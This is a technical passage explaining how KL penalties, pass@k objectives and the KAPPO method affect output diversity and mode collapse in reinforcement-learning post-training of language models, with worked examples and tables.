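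Gradient training can cause this extra concentration. Suppose a reference policy gives correct answer A with probability 0.45, correct answer B with probability 0.05, and a wrong answer otherwise, and each outcome has its own adjustable logit. Exact policy gradient ascent without a penalty raises A's logit faster because A is more probable. In the limit of small steps, the odds of A to B rise from 9:1 to about 25:1 at 90% accuracy and 80:1 at 99%. With any positive β, training to convergence would restore the 9:1 odds, but a small β pulls them back only weakly. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore attributes collapse to the expected-return objective, which the KL term only opposes. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by that outcome's current probability.

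In large networks, an update for one text also affects others. Tomihari found that internal representations of different texts were often similar, with average cosine similarities of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. When representations are similar, part of the update makes a rewarded token more likely in other contexts too. Since the model tends to sample tokens that already have high probability, its confidence increases.

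Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, address sharpening with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. If a policy succeeds on a prompt with probability q, pass@k is 1 − (1 − q)^k. With a KL penalty, the optimum for this objective is again a tilted distribution, but each prompt has its own coefficient:

β_eff = β / ( k·(1 − q*)^(k−1) )

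where q* is the success rate at the optimum. As q* approaches 1, β_eff becomes very large, since a prompt that the model usually solves gains little from further training. The table gives q* for an easy and a hard prompt.

| Reference success rate | β | q* for pass@1 | q* for pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 28% | 34% |
| 80% | 0.5 | 97% | 81% |
| 5% | 0.05 | nearly 100% | 65% |
| 80% | 0.05 | nearly 100% | 84% |

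At β = 0.5, optimising pass@4 instead of pass@1 raises the success rate on the hard prompt and lowers it on the easy one. At β = 0.05, it lowers both success rates, because four attempts already make failure unlikely. Pass@4 has a weaker effective penalty than pass@1 only when the optimal success rate q* is below about 37%. Pass@4 leaves the relative probabilities of correct answers to the same prompt unchanged, so a 9-to-1 imbalance between them remains at the optimum.

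KAPPO, a method from Matrenok and colleagues, estimates each prompt's success rate once from reference samples, then adjusts the prompt's penalty or scales its reward. It does not need k new answers per prompt during training. The researchers trained OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-4B models on mathematics and tested them on AIME 2026, a newer and harder competition. Training with k above 1 usually lowered first-attempt accuracy somewhat but improved results when the models had many attempts. One version of KAPPO matched the validation results of a dedicated pass@k algorithm with fewer new samples, and the initial estimates added at most 5% to training time.

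The exact pass@1 optimum would raise the success rate on every training prompt that the reference sometimes solves, and would therefore raise pass@k for every k. So if the original model catches up with the fine-tuned one when both have many attempts, the cause must be incomplete optimisation or poor transfer to new prompts. KAPPO seems to help by weakening the optimisation on prompts where further training mostly sharpens the output distribution.

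### What β, reward scale and KL direction can protect

At the exact optimum, the penalty ensures that each answer keeps at least a minimum fraction of its reference probability. If rewards for a prompt span a range R and the penalty coefficient is β, this minimum is exp(−R/β) under the reverse KL penalty and β/(β + R) under the forward one. Both bounds depend only on the ratio R/β.

| R/β | Minimum share kept, reverse KL | Minimum share kept, forward KL |
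|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 9% |
| 100 | about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 1% |

When β is small, the forward KL penalty preserves low-scoring answers far better than the reverse penalty does, but it preserves errors and abusive text to the same extent. Neither penalty can create variety that the reference model lacks, or make a rare correct answer more common relative to an equally rewarded one. Doing either requires a different reward or target distribution.

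No setting of β gives a similar guarantee for abilities that the training prompts don't require. To preserve those abilities, a developer can also compute the penalty on prompts that require them or mix older data into training, and should test the abilities directly in either case.
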